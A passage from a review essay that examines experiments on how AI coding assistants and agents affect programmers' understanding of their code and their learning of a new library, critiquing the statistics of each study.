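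The two groups may still have differed in how well they predicted changes. Each student answered at most three such questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 18 points worse for agent users to 17 points better. The study could therefore have missed a moderate loss among agent users. The exploratory results from Oregon State hinted at a loss on this kind of question.

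With a standard correction for making four comparisons, the differences for snippets and purpose would remain significant, but the difference for names would become borderline. By language, the loss was largest for JavaScript (64% against 95%), which contained the game's logic, and smallest for CSS (63% against 76%), where it was not significant.

Agent users also spent less time on the task, so they had less time to take in the code. Students who submitted early could have used the remaining minutes to read the files, but they had no reason to because nobody had mentioned a quiz. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of not writing code from the effect of spending less time with it.

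### Skill before the task

Balepur and colleagues used regressions to examine how the background score related to each result. A regression estimates how much an outcome differs between people who differ on one factor but match on the other factors in the calculation.

Students with higher background scores built more accurate games when they used the chatbot, but not when they used the agent, because almost all agent users did well. Background scores predicted quiz scores in both groups. A novice with an agent could therefore submit a game as accurate as an expert's but understand it less well.

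A better game was some sign of a more skilled programmer when students used the chatbot, but not when they used the agent. This matters to anyone who judges people by finished work, such as a teacher marking an assignment or an employer setting a coding test.

The pattern is close to the example in which an assistant brings all four programmers to 13 passes. It is the best evidence for decoupling so far, although it concerns prior skill and not understanding of the finished code. When Balepur and colleagues added initial accuracy to the regression for quiz scores, the adjusted R-squared (the share of variation the regression accounted for) rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. But that regression estimated one relationship across both groups, so it doesn't test for decoupling.

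The ease of the task also contributed. If nearly every agent user scores close to the maximum, accuracy can't show differences in their understanding. With a game too difficult for GPT-4.1 to build from pasted requirements, the agent users' scores might have spread out again, with more skilled users doing better. A study of newer agents would need an even harder game.

### Extending the game without the agent

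After the quiz, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to add a way of winning by occupying all four corners, colour the A symbols red and the B symbols blue, and add a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this task. Agent users had a five-minute warm-up with it first, while the others had already used it throughout the first task. The extension had its own 12 rules, marked in the same way. Afterwards, only 16% of students said they had expected to have to change their code.

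The agent users did slightly better than the chatbot users. With background score held constant, they met about half a rule more out of 12, or 4 percentage points. Both groups' JavaScript files grew by about 20 lines on average.

Balepur and colleagues attribute the near-tie to two effects that cancel out. The agent left students with a more complete game to build on but a weaker grasp of how it worked. The researchers estimated both effects with a path model, a set of linked regressions that divides the total difference between possible routes. Here are their estimates, converted into rules out of 12.

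| Route from using the agent to extension score | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through a more accurate first game | +2.1 rules | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| Through lower comprehension | −2.4 rules | −4.1 to −0.8 |
| By any other route | +0.8 rules | −2.2 to 3.8 |
| Total | +0.5 rules | −2.0 to 2.9 |

Without the benefit of the more accurate first game, agent users' small advantage becomes a disadvantage of more than one and a half rules. Balepur and colleagues emphasise this reversal and take it as a sign that agent users' extension scores came from their initial success rather than from understanding.

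It makes sense to take the first game into account, because six of the 12 extension rules fail automatically if the game has no code for placing symbols or for detecting a win. A chatbot user who ran out of time before writing the win detection had to write it during the extension before the four-corners rule could pass. That student might score badly despite understanding all the code in the unfinished game.

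But adjusting for the first game introduces a different problem, because the tool affected how good that game was. Suppose each group has ten strong and ten weak programmers, and neither tool affects how well people extend code. Strong programmers meet 10 extension rules and weak ones meet 6, so both groups average 8. With the agent, everyone's first game meets 14 of the 15 rules. With the chatbot, the strong programmers' first games meet 14 and the weak programmers' meet 8.

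If we compare only the people whose first game met 14 rules, the agent users still average 8 rules, but the chatbot users average 10, because only the strong chatbot users reached 14. The agent appears to lower the average by two rules, even though in this example it didn't affect anyone's ability.

Balepur and colleagues reduce this bias by including the background score in their regressions. They can't remove it entirely, because 12 multiple-choice questions don't measure everything that makes someone good at this task. For example, one of the possible questions asks how the `rem` unit sets a font size. A correct answer is weak evidence that a student can plan a program or tried hard that day, and both would help with the first game and the extension.

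The estimated effect of lower comprehension has a similar weakness, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not students' understanding. Students who scored higher on the quiz also did better on the extension, perhaps because they understood their code or because they were better programmers in ways the background score didn't measure.

Only the total compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, and its interval is wide. The data are compatible with an effect of the agent anywhere from two fewer rules to almost three more. Balepur and colleagues conclude in their abstract that agents "do not prepare users to extend their code". A safer conclusion is that students who built the game with an agent were about as ready to extend it as those who wrote most of it themselves, though the uncertainty is large. The agent users presumably also finished with a more complete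 game, since they started ahead on the original rules.

The paper also gives two different figures for how much of the variation in extension scores its regression explains. Background score and choice of tool account for only 5%. Adding initial accuracy and comprehension raises this to 34% according to the text, but to 22% according to a caption, and the appendix doesn't show which is correct. Either figure leaves about two-thirds or more of the variation in how well students extended their games unexplained.

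Students' remarks fit the idea that having good starting code and understanding it well are separate advantages. Several agent users found the extension easier because the code had comments, clear function names or a modular structure. One wrote that "Comments made it easy to understand where to add new features", but added that everything was much harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed the code.

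A cleaner test would ask another student, who had never seen the game, to extend each agent user's finished version. If the newcomer did this as well as the original student, the original student would have gained nothing from supervising the agent while it built the game.

### Students knew, and preferred the agent

Right after submitting the first game, students rated their experience from 1 to 5. Compared with chatbot users, agent users found their tool more helpful and reported less effort, but they rated their understanding of the code lower. Chatbot users rated their understanding at 4.2 on average.

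These self-ratings were fairly accurate. Across both groups, they accounted for about a third of the variation in quiz scores, and ratings of how easily a student could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in extension scores. By contrast, Lehtinen and colleagues summarised earlier classroom research in which students were confident about questions they often got wrong. Part of the agreement between ratings and scores in this study may come from differences between the groups. If agent users as a whole rated themselves lower and scored lower, ratings and scores would be related even if individuals within each group judged themselves badly.

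Students still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Even those who had just used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 for future tasks and the chatbot 2.7. They rated working without AI lowest, at 1.9, and having both tools and switching between them highest, at 4.1. These students had not yet used the agent in the experiment, so they were judging it from its description and any similar tools they already knew.

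After the extension, many students wrote that the agent had demanded little effort. One said "I didn't have to think at all." Others saw the game working in the preview and felt no need to look at the changes. One rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Students who accepted edits without checking them tended to score lower on the quiz. In Appelt and Glauben's experiment, 24 developers also reported less effort, with a 57% lower workload using Copilot's agent than using its chat mode. According to the logs, developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision.

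Some students did not enjoy handing work over to the agent. One complained that it might change something unexpected or destroy existing functions, and another wished it had made them understand where code should go. One found that the chatbot had helped them remember how to use the code later. But one student who acknowledged that the chatbot was useful for learning also asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when the AI could build the website anyway.

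## Code written alone, with an AI chat, or by someone else

In the Oregon State and browser-game experiments, people completed more of the task with some tools than with others, which makes it harder to compare how well they understood the result. Oertel and colleagues, at the University of Rostock and FHDW Hannover, avoided this problem by having participants work on their code until it passed its tests.

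Their experiment, published in November 2026, had 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one Java method (Java's term for a function) alone and another with a chat assistant. They then searched both methods, and a third they had never seen, for mutations, which were small errors the researchers had planted. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one also shows how people handle code they had no part in producing.

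### How the tasks rotated

Each participant wrote one of three tasks alone, wrote another with the chat and skipped the remaining one. The tasks can come in six orders, and there are six ways to match them with the three conditions, which makes 36 possible sequences.

Without this rotation, an easy task might always have benefited the same condition. The rotation also spreads practice and tiredness roughly evenly across the conditions, unlike the fixed order at Oregon State. Because each participant worked under all three conditions, the researchers could compare people with themselves instead of with stronger or weaker programmers.

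Participants read each task description and said they were ready to start before they learned whether they would use the chat, work without it or skip the task. Otherwise, those expecting an assistant might have skimmed the description. By the third task, however, participants could work out which condition was left. They also knew from the description what the unseen method was supposed to do.

### Why the researchers hid the purpose

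Participants would have thought from the briefing that the aim was to produce correct code quickly. Nobody told them they would have to find errors in it later, since a warning might have led them to study code they would otherwise just paste in.

A warning doesn't always have this effect, though. In the experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), a warning helped people who had to offload as much as possible. But among people who could choose, those who offloaded more still remembered less, even when they knew about the test. The Rostock participants had to use the chat for one task but could decide how much to rely on it, so it's hard to say how much a warning would have changed their results.

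### Why the code had to pass first

When a participant submitted a method, the researchers ran a prepared set of tests on it. If a test failed, they showed the participant an input, the expected output and what the method had returned, and the participant went back to work. The clock stopped during testing and feedback.

This step ensured that the methods contained no errors that the tests could detect before the researchers planted some. If the AI-assisted methods had already been faulty, participants would have been searching code with unplanned errors as well as planted ones. Both methods had also met the same standard, so any difference in how well participants understood them existed despite equal test results.

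However, participants spent longer on the method they wrote alone (24 minutes 41 seconds on average) than on the AI-assisted one (14 minutes 31 seconds). As in the browser-game experiment, the effect of writing the code is mixed up with the effect of spending longer on it. Five participants believed that the mistakes they had made while programming helped them guess where errors might be. If they were right, they benefited from struggling with the task, and a good assistant removes some of that struggle.

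### Searching for mutations

Suppose the task is to find the longest run of days on which the temperature was above a limit. A correct method might look like this:

```java
static int longestWarmSpell(int[] temps, int limit) {
    int longest = 0;
    int current = 0;
    for (int t : temps) {
        if (t > limit) {
            current++;
            longest = Math.max(longest, current);
        } else {
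            current = 0;
        }
    }
    return longest;
}
```

A mutation could change `current = 0` inside the `else` to `current = 1`. The code would still compile, but it would count any warm spell after a cool day as one day longer than it was. With a limit of 20 and temperatures of 18, 25 and 26, the method would return 3 instead of 2. With temperatures of 25, 26 and 18, it would still return 2, because the cool day comes after the warm ones.

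Someone who typed the original line a few minutes ago may remember the zero, but anyone else has to work out that the line resets the count and that there should be no count to carry over after a cool day.

During the search, participants saw the task description, a sample call and the altered code, and could not use outside help. Each method they had produced contained four mutations and the unseen method contained five, so that participants could not rely on finding the same number of errors every time.

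Oertel and colleagues combined speed and success into one measure, the search time divided by the number of mutations found. For participants who found none, they used the total search time. A participant who finds all four mutations in two minutes takes 30 seconds per mutation, but so does one who finds two in one minute and gives up. Readers therefore also need to consider the share of mutations found.

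Some independent evidence supports measuring time. Arvan and Chaparro (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, asked five professional engineers to agree on a ranking of eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. They then had 44 students work on the same code and checked which of 14 measures best matched the ranking. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched it best, and time generally matched it better than correctness did. This shows that slow answers are a reasonable sign of difficult code, but because the engineers ranked code rather than people, it doesn't show that a slow search is a sign that someone understands the code badly.

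A search for errors also tests only part of comprehension. *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research* (Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between analysing individual parts of a program, forming an overall picture of it and judging whether it is correct or well written. It places debugging in the last category. It also cites evidence that people notice errors while working out what code does, which the mutation search assumes. But a participant who finds every mutation in `longestWarmSpell` might still struggle to extend it to return the dates of the warm spell.

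### What participants found

| Average | Own code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Total search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per mutation, as measured | 37.1 s | 60.4 s | 108.5 s |
| Time per mutation, from the statistical model | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants did best with code they had written alone and worst with unseen code. They missed about 12 more mutations out of 140 in AI-assisted code than in code they had written alone, or one extra error for every three people. They raised three false alarms in their own code, four in AI-assisted code and 17 in unseen code.

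The model's times are lower because Oertel and colleagues calculated them on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few very slow searches. The model also adjusts for the task, its position in the session, and participants' experience and skill.

According to the model, participants needed 22% less time per mutation in their own code than in AI-assisted code (p = 0.043). The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38% less time, so the true difference could be negligible or large. The evidence that AI-assisted code is easier to search than unseen code is much stronger (52% less time per mutation, p < 0.001).

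Participants took 2.68 times as long per mutation in unseen code as in their own, which is 168% longer. The paper mistakenly states that they took "268% longer" with their own code than with unseen code, which reverses the comparison and treats the ratio as a percentage increase.

A language model had generated two of the three unseen solutions. One participant said the unseen method was easier to follow than the AI-assisted one because human-written code usually is, but a model had generated that unseen method too. AI wrote much of the code in both the unseen and AI-assisted conditions, so the large difference between them probably comes from what participants did with the assistant's code, such as prompting for it, reading it and getting it to pass the tests. By contrast, the difference between participants' own code and unseen code combines the effect of having worked on the code with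 any effect of who wrote it.

Among people with the same coding proficiency, each additional year of professional programming was associated with about 5% more search time per mutation. Peitek and colleagues had also found that experience poorly predicted how efficiently people read code.

### How much of the advantage remained

According to the model, participants found each mutation 54.7 seconds faster in code they had written alone than in unseen code (32.5 versus 87.2 seconds). In code they had written with an AI assistant, they were 45.6 seconds faster than in unseen code (41.6 versus 87.2 seconds), so they kept about 83% of the time advantage they had in code written alone.

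The 83% figure depends heavily on the choice of measure. AI-assisted code kept only 67% of the advantage in the unadjusted averages, where slow searches count for more, and 61% when the measure was the share of mutations found rather than time. All three figures suggest that participants understood AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen, but 83% is the most favourable to the assistant.

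The extra mutation in the unseen code affects these figures too. Suppose someone takes 60 seconds to read a method and then 20 seconds to find each mutation. That averages 35 seconds per mutation with four mutations but 32 with five, because the reading time is spread over more of them. The fifth mutation may therefore have made unseen code look slightly easier by this measure. But participants who had already found four mutations in each of the other methods might have stopped after four in the unseen one, which would limit the share they found to 80%. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair. The extra mutation doesn't affect the difference between own and AI-assisted code, which had four mutations each.

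Using the chat saved participants an average of 10 minutes 10 seconds of programming but added 30 seconds to their search for errors. Someone who only had to write the method and check it once would have been far better off with the assistant, provided they found the errors.

But participants also missed more errors in the AI-assisted code, and the 30 seconds do not include the time needed to deal with those errors. If a missed error reaches customers or corrupts data, repairing the damage could easily take more than ten minutes. A programmer may also have to return to the code many times, although each visit would presumably improve their understanding of it. Oertel and colleagues describe the missing understanding as a small cognitive debt that participants quickly repaid, but they note that the missed mutations show a loss of quality as well as time.

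Participants did not obviously use the time they saved to check the code more thoroughly. In the interviews, ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one recalled thinking "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." In the screen recordings, 27 of the 35 ran the tests themselves when they had the chat, compared with 25 when they worked alone.

### Remembering or understanding

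After the search, the researchers asked participants about each error they had marked. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the mutations they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in AI-assisted code.

Memory could therefore explain much of why participants did better on their own code. They found 88.5% of the mutations there, so they found about 52% of all mutations in their own code from memory. For AI-assisted code, the figure is about 27%. They found roughly 76% of the remaining mutations in their own code and 72% of those in AI-assisted code, compared with 67% of all mutations in unseen code, where they had no original to remember.

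These figures are much closer together than the overall results. On this rough calculation, when participants had to work out the errors, they were almost as good at finding them in AI-assisted code as in their own.

The calculation relies on people knowing how they found an error, which they may not. Participants may also have caught the easiest errors from memory first, leaving harder ones in their own code. In that case, the 76% would understate how well they understood that code. It also isn't always possible to separate memory from understanding. A person may remember that `current` should reset to zero because they once worked out why it has to.

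Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall more than comprehension. They argue that a programmer returning to code draws on both. That is reasonable for code written an hour ago, but recall and comprehension may last for different lengths of time.

### Most participants reported no difference

After programming and before the search, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each method they had produced. Two interviews were missing, which left 33 people.

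| How participants rated the two methods | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Both equally | 18 |
| Own code higher | 12 |
| AI-assisted code higher | 3 |

People rated their own code 4.7 on average and the AI-assisted code 4.3. Many ratings were at the maximum of 5, which 24 people gave their own code and 17 gave the AI-assisted code. A finer scale might have revealed differences among people who rated both methods equally.

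Each additional rating point was associated with about 20% less search time per mutation (p = 0.041). When the model included the ratings, the difference between own and AI-assisted code was no longer significant (p = 0.273), although participants were still an estimated 15% faster with their own. The difference may still be real, because this model had fewer observations and the ratings will absorb part of the effect if people rate AI-assisted code lower because they understand it less.

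The ratings may not be very reliable. Arvan and Chaparro found that students' subjective ratings only weakly matched the experts' ranking, though the experts were judging how difficult the code was, not how well anyone understood it. Krüger and Hebig (2020), in *What developers (care to) recall*, interviewed developers about their own systems and found that the developers rated their knowledge lower as they reflected on it. The Rostock participants might also have given lower ratings after searching their code for errors.

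The participants' later comments were much more negative. All 33 agreed that, in general, they understand generated code less well than code they write themselves, and nine said that generated code usually feels more like unknown code. But the researchers asked after the search and after revealing the purpose of the experiment, when participants could guess the expected result. The earlier ratings are better evidence of what people noticed on their own, and more than half of those ratings showed no difference.

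### A small model, short methods and no delay

The assistant was weak by current standards. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 32B* lists it as a small, deprecated model released in April 2025. Oertel and colleagues also switched off its thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that it scored 29.1 without this mode and 60.6 with it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. By August 2026, a smaller model in the same family had caught up with much larger ones on a general index of AI ability (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

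A better assistant would probably save more programming time, but it could either improve or weaken people's understanding of the code. If its first answer always works, people have less reason to read the code or write another prompt. Oertel and colleagues found slower searches among people who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task. But a better model might write code that is closer to what the programmer expects. Eight participants blamed their weaker understanding on generated code that differed from what they expected, for instance because it used unfamiliar functions or was more complicated than they thought necessary.

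The methods were also short enough to read in a couple of minutes, which helped participants pick up whatever they had missed. In a large program, a programmer may need to know how a method affects code in several other files, and can't reread everything each time. Three participants saw little or no difference on tasks this small but expected a bigger one on larger tasks. If they are right, the 30 seconds lost in the search are a poor measure of the disadvantage of using AI throughout a project.

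The search took place in the same session as the programming, whereas professionals often return to code weeks or months later. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with a file they had worked on. For developers who had committed changes on only one day, the researchers estimated the share of familiarity left after *t* days as e^(−t/65), which falls to half after about 45 days. Developers reported more familiarity if they had written more of the file (a correlation of 0.55) or changed it on more days (0.67). They rated their own familiarity, which may not match what they could do with the file.

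If participants at Rostock did better on code they had written themselves mainly because they remembered exact lines, much of that advantage could be gone within a couple of months. They would then search both of their methods about equally well, and perhaps not much better than unseen code. But if writing the code also helped them understand why each part is there, that understanding could outlast their memory of the lines. Repeating the search with the same participants six weeks later would help show which is true.

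## Learning an unfamiliar library with an AI assistant

Programmers often have to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code with its own rules. What they learn about it is useful in every later program that uses it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn a new library less well when an AI assistant can write the code for them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme.

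### The library and the quiz

The library was Trio, which Python programmers use for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on one job while another waits for something, such as a file download. This short program, which is not from the experiment, shows the main ideas.

```python
import trio

async def make(item, seconds):
    await trio.sleep(seconds)
    print(item)

async def breakfast():
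    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(make, "toast", 3)
        nursery.start_soon(make, "tea", 2)
    print("ready")

trio.run(breakfast)
```

A nursery is a block that starts jobs and does not end until all of them have finished. The program prints "tea" after two seconds, "toast" after three and then "ready", so breakfast takes three seconds instead of five.

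If someone deletes `await`, the program prints both items at once, because Python creates the pause but never runs it. If someone writes `start_soon(make("toast", 3))`, Trio reports an error, because `start_soon` takes the function itself, not the result of calling it. If the toast job fails early, Trio cancels the tea as well, and the program never prints "ready".

Shen and Tamkin's quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on seven concepts of this kind. Conceptual questions asked, for example, what happens to a parent task when one of its jobs fails. Code-reading questions asked people to work out when each job in a program starts and finishes. Debugging questions asked them to find the fault in a snippet, such as a nursery opened incorrectly. The researchers left out code-writing questions because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with an AI query or web search. They registered the marking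 scheme before the experiment.

### Who took part and what they did

Shen and Tamkin paid crowd workers a flat $150 to take part. They accepted only people who had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly, had tried AI coding tools and had never used Trio. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, and analysed data from 26 people in each group. Most were professional or freelance programmers. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

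After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone received starter code and a brief explanation of the Trio concepts, and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution to either task.

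Nobody was allowed AI during the quiz. Unlike the participants in the browser-game and Rostock experiments, these developers knew a quiz was coming. But they were also told to finish the tasks as fast as possible, and their fee did not depend on their score.

In two pilots on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and checked screen recordings, which they had for 51 of the 52 people in the main experiment.

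### Lower scores, but no clear gain in speed

| | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 | 0.11 (calculated from the counts) |
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 min | about 25 min | 0.39 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 | not reported |
| Average quiz score | about 50% | about 65% | 0.01 |

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (Cohen's d = 0.74). The 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 7 points, so the loss could be slight or very large. Adjusting for how quickly people completed the warm-up barely changed the estimate.

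Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's text gives the averages as 50% and 67%, but its chart shows about 65% for the control group, which fits the 4.15-point difference better. The AI group scored almost a quarter lower than the control group.

The difference was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and they do not report whether the differences between question types were significant. With 14 questions split among three types, a couple of hard ones could have changed the order. The abstract is therefore too definite when it lists conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging as all impaired.

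There was no clear evidence that AI users were faster or more successful. They saved two minutes on average, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from about six and a half minutes saved to two and a half lost. All of the AI users finished, while four people without AI did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was small enough that it could have missed a useful speed-up. The 35-minute limit may also have hidden part of one, since nobody knows how much longer those four people would have needed.

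An earlier pilot with 20 people did find a performance gain. AI users were significantly faster, and 90% of them finished both tasks, compared with 60% of the control group, but they scored far lower on the quiz. Recordings showed control participants losing time to ordinary Python syntax, such as string formatting. Shen and Tamkin considered this irrelevant to learning Trio and added syntax hints for the main experiment. The hints made the experiment a fairer test of learning but a less realistic test of productivity, because part of an assistant's use is that people don't have to look up syntax.

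Some AI users also spent much of their time using the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total and as much as six on a single question. Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half of the AI users retyped at least some of its code by hand, and calculates that the rest were 25% faster than the control group. That comparison excludes people based on how they chose to work, so the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned. Still, it suggests that a tool that inserts code directly would have saved more time. Retyping did not seem to help people learn, since those who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

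### A different gap from the one at Oregon State

At Oregon State, graduate students passed more tests with Copilot but understood the code about as well as they did without it. In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, participants who used AI learned less and did not clearly perform better. This is evidence that using AI can reduce learning, but not that it creates a comprehension-performance gap, which requires better task results. Their pilot fits the definition of a gap, but it is weak evidence because it had only 20 participants.

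The experiment also gives no sign that performance and understanding had stopped going together. In each group, with or without AI, people who spent less time actively coding tended to score higher on the quiz, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experience. Active coding time is only a rough measure of performance, though.

The quizzes also measured different things. Anthropic describes the experiment as a test of whether AI users were less likely to understand the code they had just written, but the quiz was about Trio in general. In Balepur and colleagues' terms, that quiz tested learning, whereas the Oregon State quiz tested understanding of one codebase. Someone could get full marks on the Trio quiz and still not understand a large application built with Trio. The two kinds of knowledge do overlap, because a reader who doesn't know what `await` does can't predict what `breakfast` will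 print.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates what people produce with a tool from what they can later do without it. On this view, even an experienced professional is forming a skill when learning an unfamiliar library. That fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that the control group scored higher at every experience level, although only four participants had less than four years of coding experience.

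### Were the errors the lesson?

Control participants ran into more errors, including more that were specific to Trio. Two of the most instructive were forgetting an `await` and calling a function too early, as in the breakfast example. The quiz tested these same concepts, so one could object that it favoured people who had just made those mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin regard those mistakes as the likely reason the control group learned more. If developers learn Trio by making mistakes and finding out why, an assistant that writes correct code removes that chance to learn. The quiz would then have measured a real gap in knowledge that any user of the library needs. But the overlap makes it harder to say how much the groups differed on parts of Trio that don't cause common errors. Outsiders can't check this because the paper includes only sample questions.

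The explanation remains untested, since nobody randomly assigned errors. The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* gives a reason to doubt its simplest form, that people learn more when they meet more errors. Four AI users repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or check their code. They took the longest of all the AI users and, according to the review, met the most errors, yet they had the lowest scores. If errors teach anything, it is probably because people work out the cause themselves.

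The same review also objects that the coding platform apparently had no code completion, so the control group lacked ordinary tools as well as AI. It concludes that the experiment compared tools with no tools, under more stress for the control group, and can't show whether AI impairs learning. This is a reasonable objection to the timings. It is less convincing as an explanation of the quiz scores, because stress and poor tools would normally lower the control group's scores, which were higher than the AI group's. Still, the lack of code completion may account for some of the difference if it forced people to look things up and remember them. A third group with a normal editor but no AI would help separate this effect from the effect of having no chat assistant.

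### One hour, one quiz and a chat window

Several critics object that a quiz taken minutes after the task does not measure lasting skill. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* asks what would have happened after four hours, a day or a week, and Anthropic also leaves the question open. A later trial with students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found that AI users were as far behind in recall 48 hours later as right after the session. That makes it less likely that such a loss disappears overnight, but two days is a short time to learn a skill.

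Testing people in only one session is a more serious limit. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that about ten minutes of AI help on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension made people do worse and give up more often once the help was removed. This shows that brief use can have an immediate effect, but not that the effect accumulates over repeated sessions.

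Longer studies have found smaller differences in learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined studies that compared programming students' exam results after a period of learning with or without AI. When the exam did not allow AI, the average effect was close to zero (−0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.24). The search for studies ended in December 2025, so the analysis did not include Shen and Tamkin's experiment, whose estimate would be about −0.7 on the same scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Among those who had not qualified for major contests that ban AI, users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved slightly less. A typical difference in practice style corresponded to a shortfall of about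 6% of the average gain. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as solving more problems on the first attempt, so the result can't show that AI use caused the shortfall.

The instruction to hurry may matter more than the length of the session. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use GPT-4o, the same model as in the Trio experiment. On a test without AI, they scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the students who weren't allowed to use it, and 0.21 higher a week later.

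These students knew that their main task was to learn, and their pay depended on how well they did. The Trio participants had neither incentive. One of them wrote, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy", and another wanted to understand Trio better but felt there was no time. The two studies also differed in subject and kind of participant, so the contrast doesn't prove that incentives explain the opposite results. Repeating the Trio experiment with payment for quiz points would test this directly. Scores within the AI group also varied widely with how people used the assistant, which suggests that access alone doesn't determine what they learn.

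Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because an agent requires even less participation than a chat. The agent users' lower quiz scores in the browser-game experiment are consistent with this, but that experiment did not test how well people learn a library.

Agents might also give people more chances to learn by letting them finish more tasks. Goedecke imagines a programmer who learns 75% as much per task and would need to complete a third more tasks to make up for it. The AI group in the Trio experiment scored about three-quarters as high as the control group but was only about 8% faster, so the extra tasks it had time for would not have been enough. A faster tool might allow enough extra tasks to make up the difference, provided that each one taught something new.

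### A company studying its own kind of product

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see coding assistants, and its own reviewers gave the experiment ethical approval. But the main result is unflattering to coding assistants, and the trade publication DevClass (2026) credits the company for reporting it. The post on sicpers.info notes that the assistant ran on a competitor's model. In its account, Anthropic also mentions the learning modes in its own product and in ChatGPT, which the experiment did not test. Shen and Tamkin registered the experiment in advance and published annotations of the screen recordings, which are better reasons to trust the result than the company's apparent willingness to publish bad news.

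Shen and Tamkin are interested in the subject partly because people will need to supervise AI. If AI writes more of the code, people will have to notice when it is wrong and work out why, and Shen and Tamkin worry that developers who learn with AI may never acquire those skills. The larger loss on debugging questions is consistent with this concern. But no participant reviewed an AI system's work after the tasks, and in practice a supervisor could run tests or ask another model for help. In the experiment, the developers who used AI knew less about Trio after an hour, which could make them worse at checking code that uses it.

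## Student trials that tested memory and concepts after the task

Teachers use the mark on a programming exercise as a sign of what a student has learned. Two trials published in 2026 checked how reliable that sign is when students have AI, by testing them without help after an exercise. At the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, students who had used ChatGPT remembered less afterwards. The other trial, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), was five times as large and found no significant difference in learning, even when the AI was a tutor that withheld the solution.

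### The same quiz twice, two days apart

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues ran the UNSW trial, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, with students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three increasingly difficult functions in C. 31 of them had ChatGPT-4.5 and no search engine, and 28 had Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers dropped three students who never reached the last function and one who had ChatGPT but didn't use it, which left 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with Google.

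| Average | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the code, from automated tests | 89% | 69% |
| Time on the three functions | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Same quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The quiz had ten open questions, which students answered without seeing their code. Some were about general programming concepts and others about details of the student's own solutions. Three markers, who didn't know which group a student was in, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The ChatGPT group scored 0.71 standard deviations lower right after the task and 0.77 lower two days later. Both differences are statistically significant, but the sample is small, and the first could plausibly be from about 3 to 20 percentage points.

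ChatGPT users also spent a third less time on the code. Both groups spent about four minutes on the first function, but on the last one the students without AI worked nearly twice as long, and three ChatGPT users finished it in under a minute. As in the browser-game experiment, the results don't separate the effect of writing less code from the effect of spending less time on it. Bergh and colleagues did not adjust for time because the tool caused the difference, and adjusting for it would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure.

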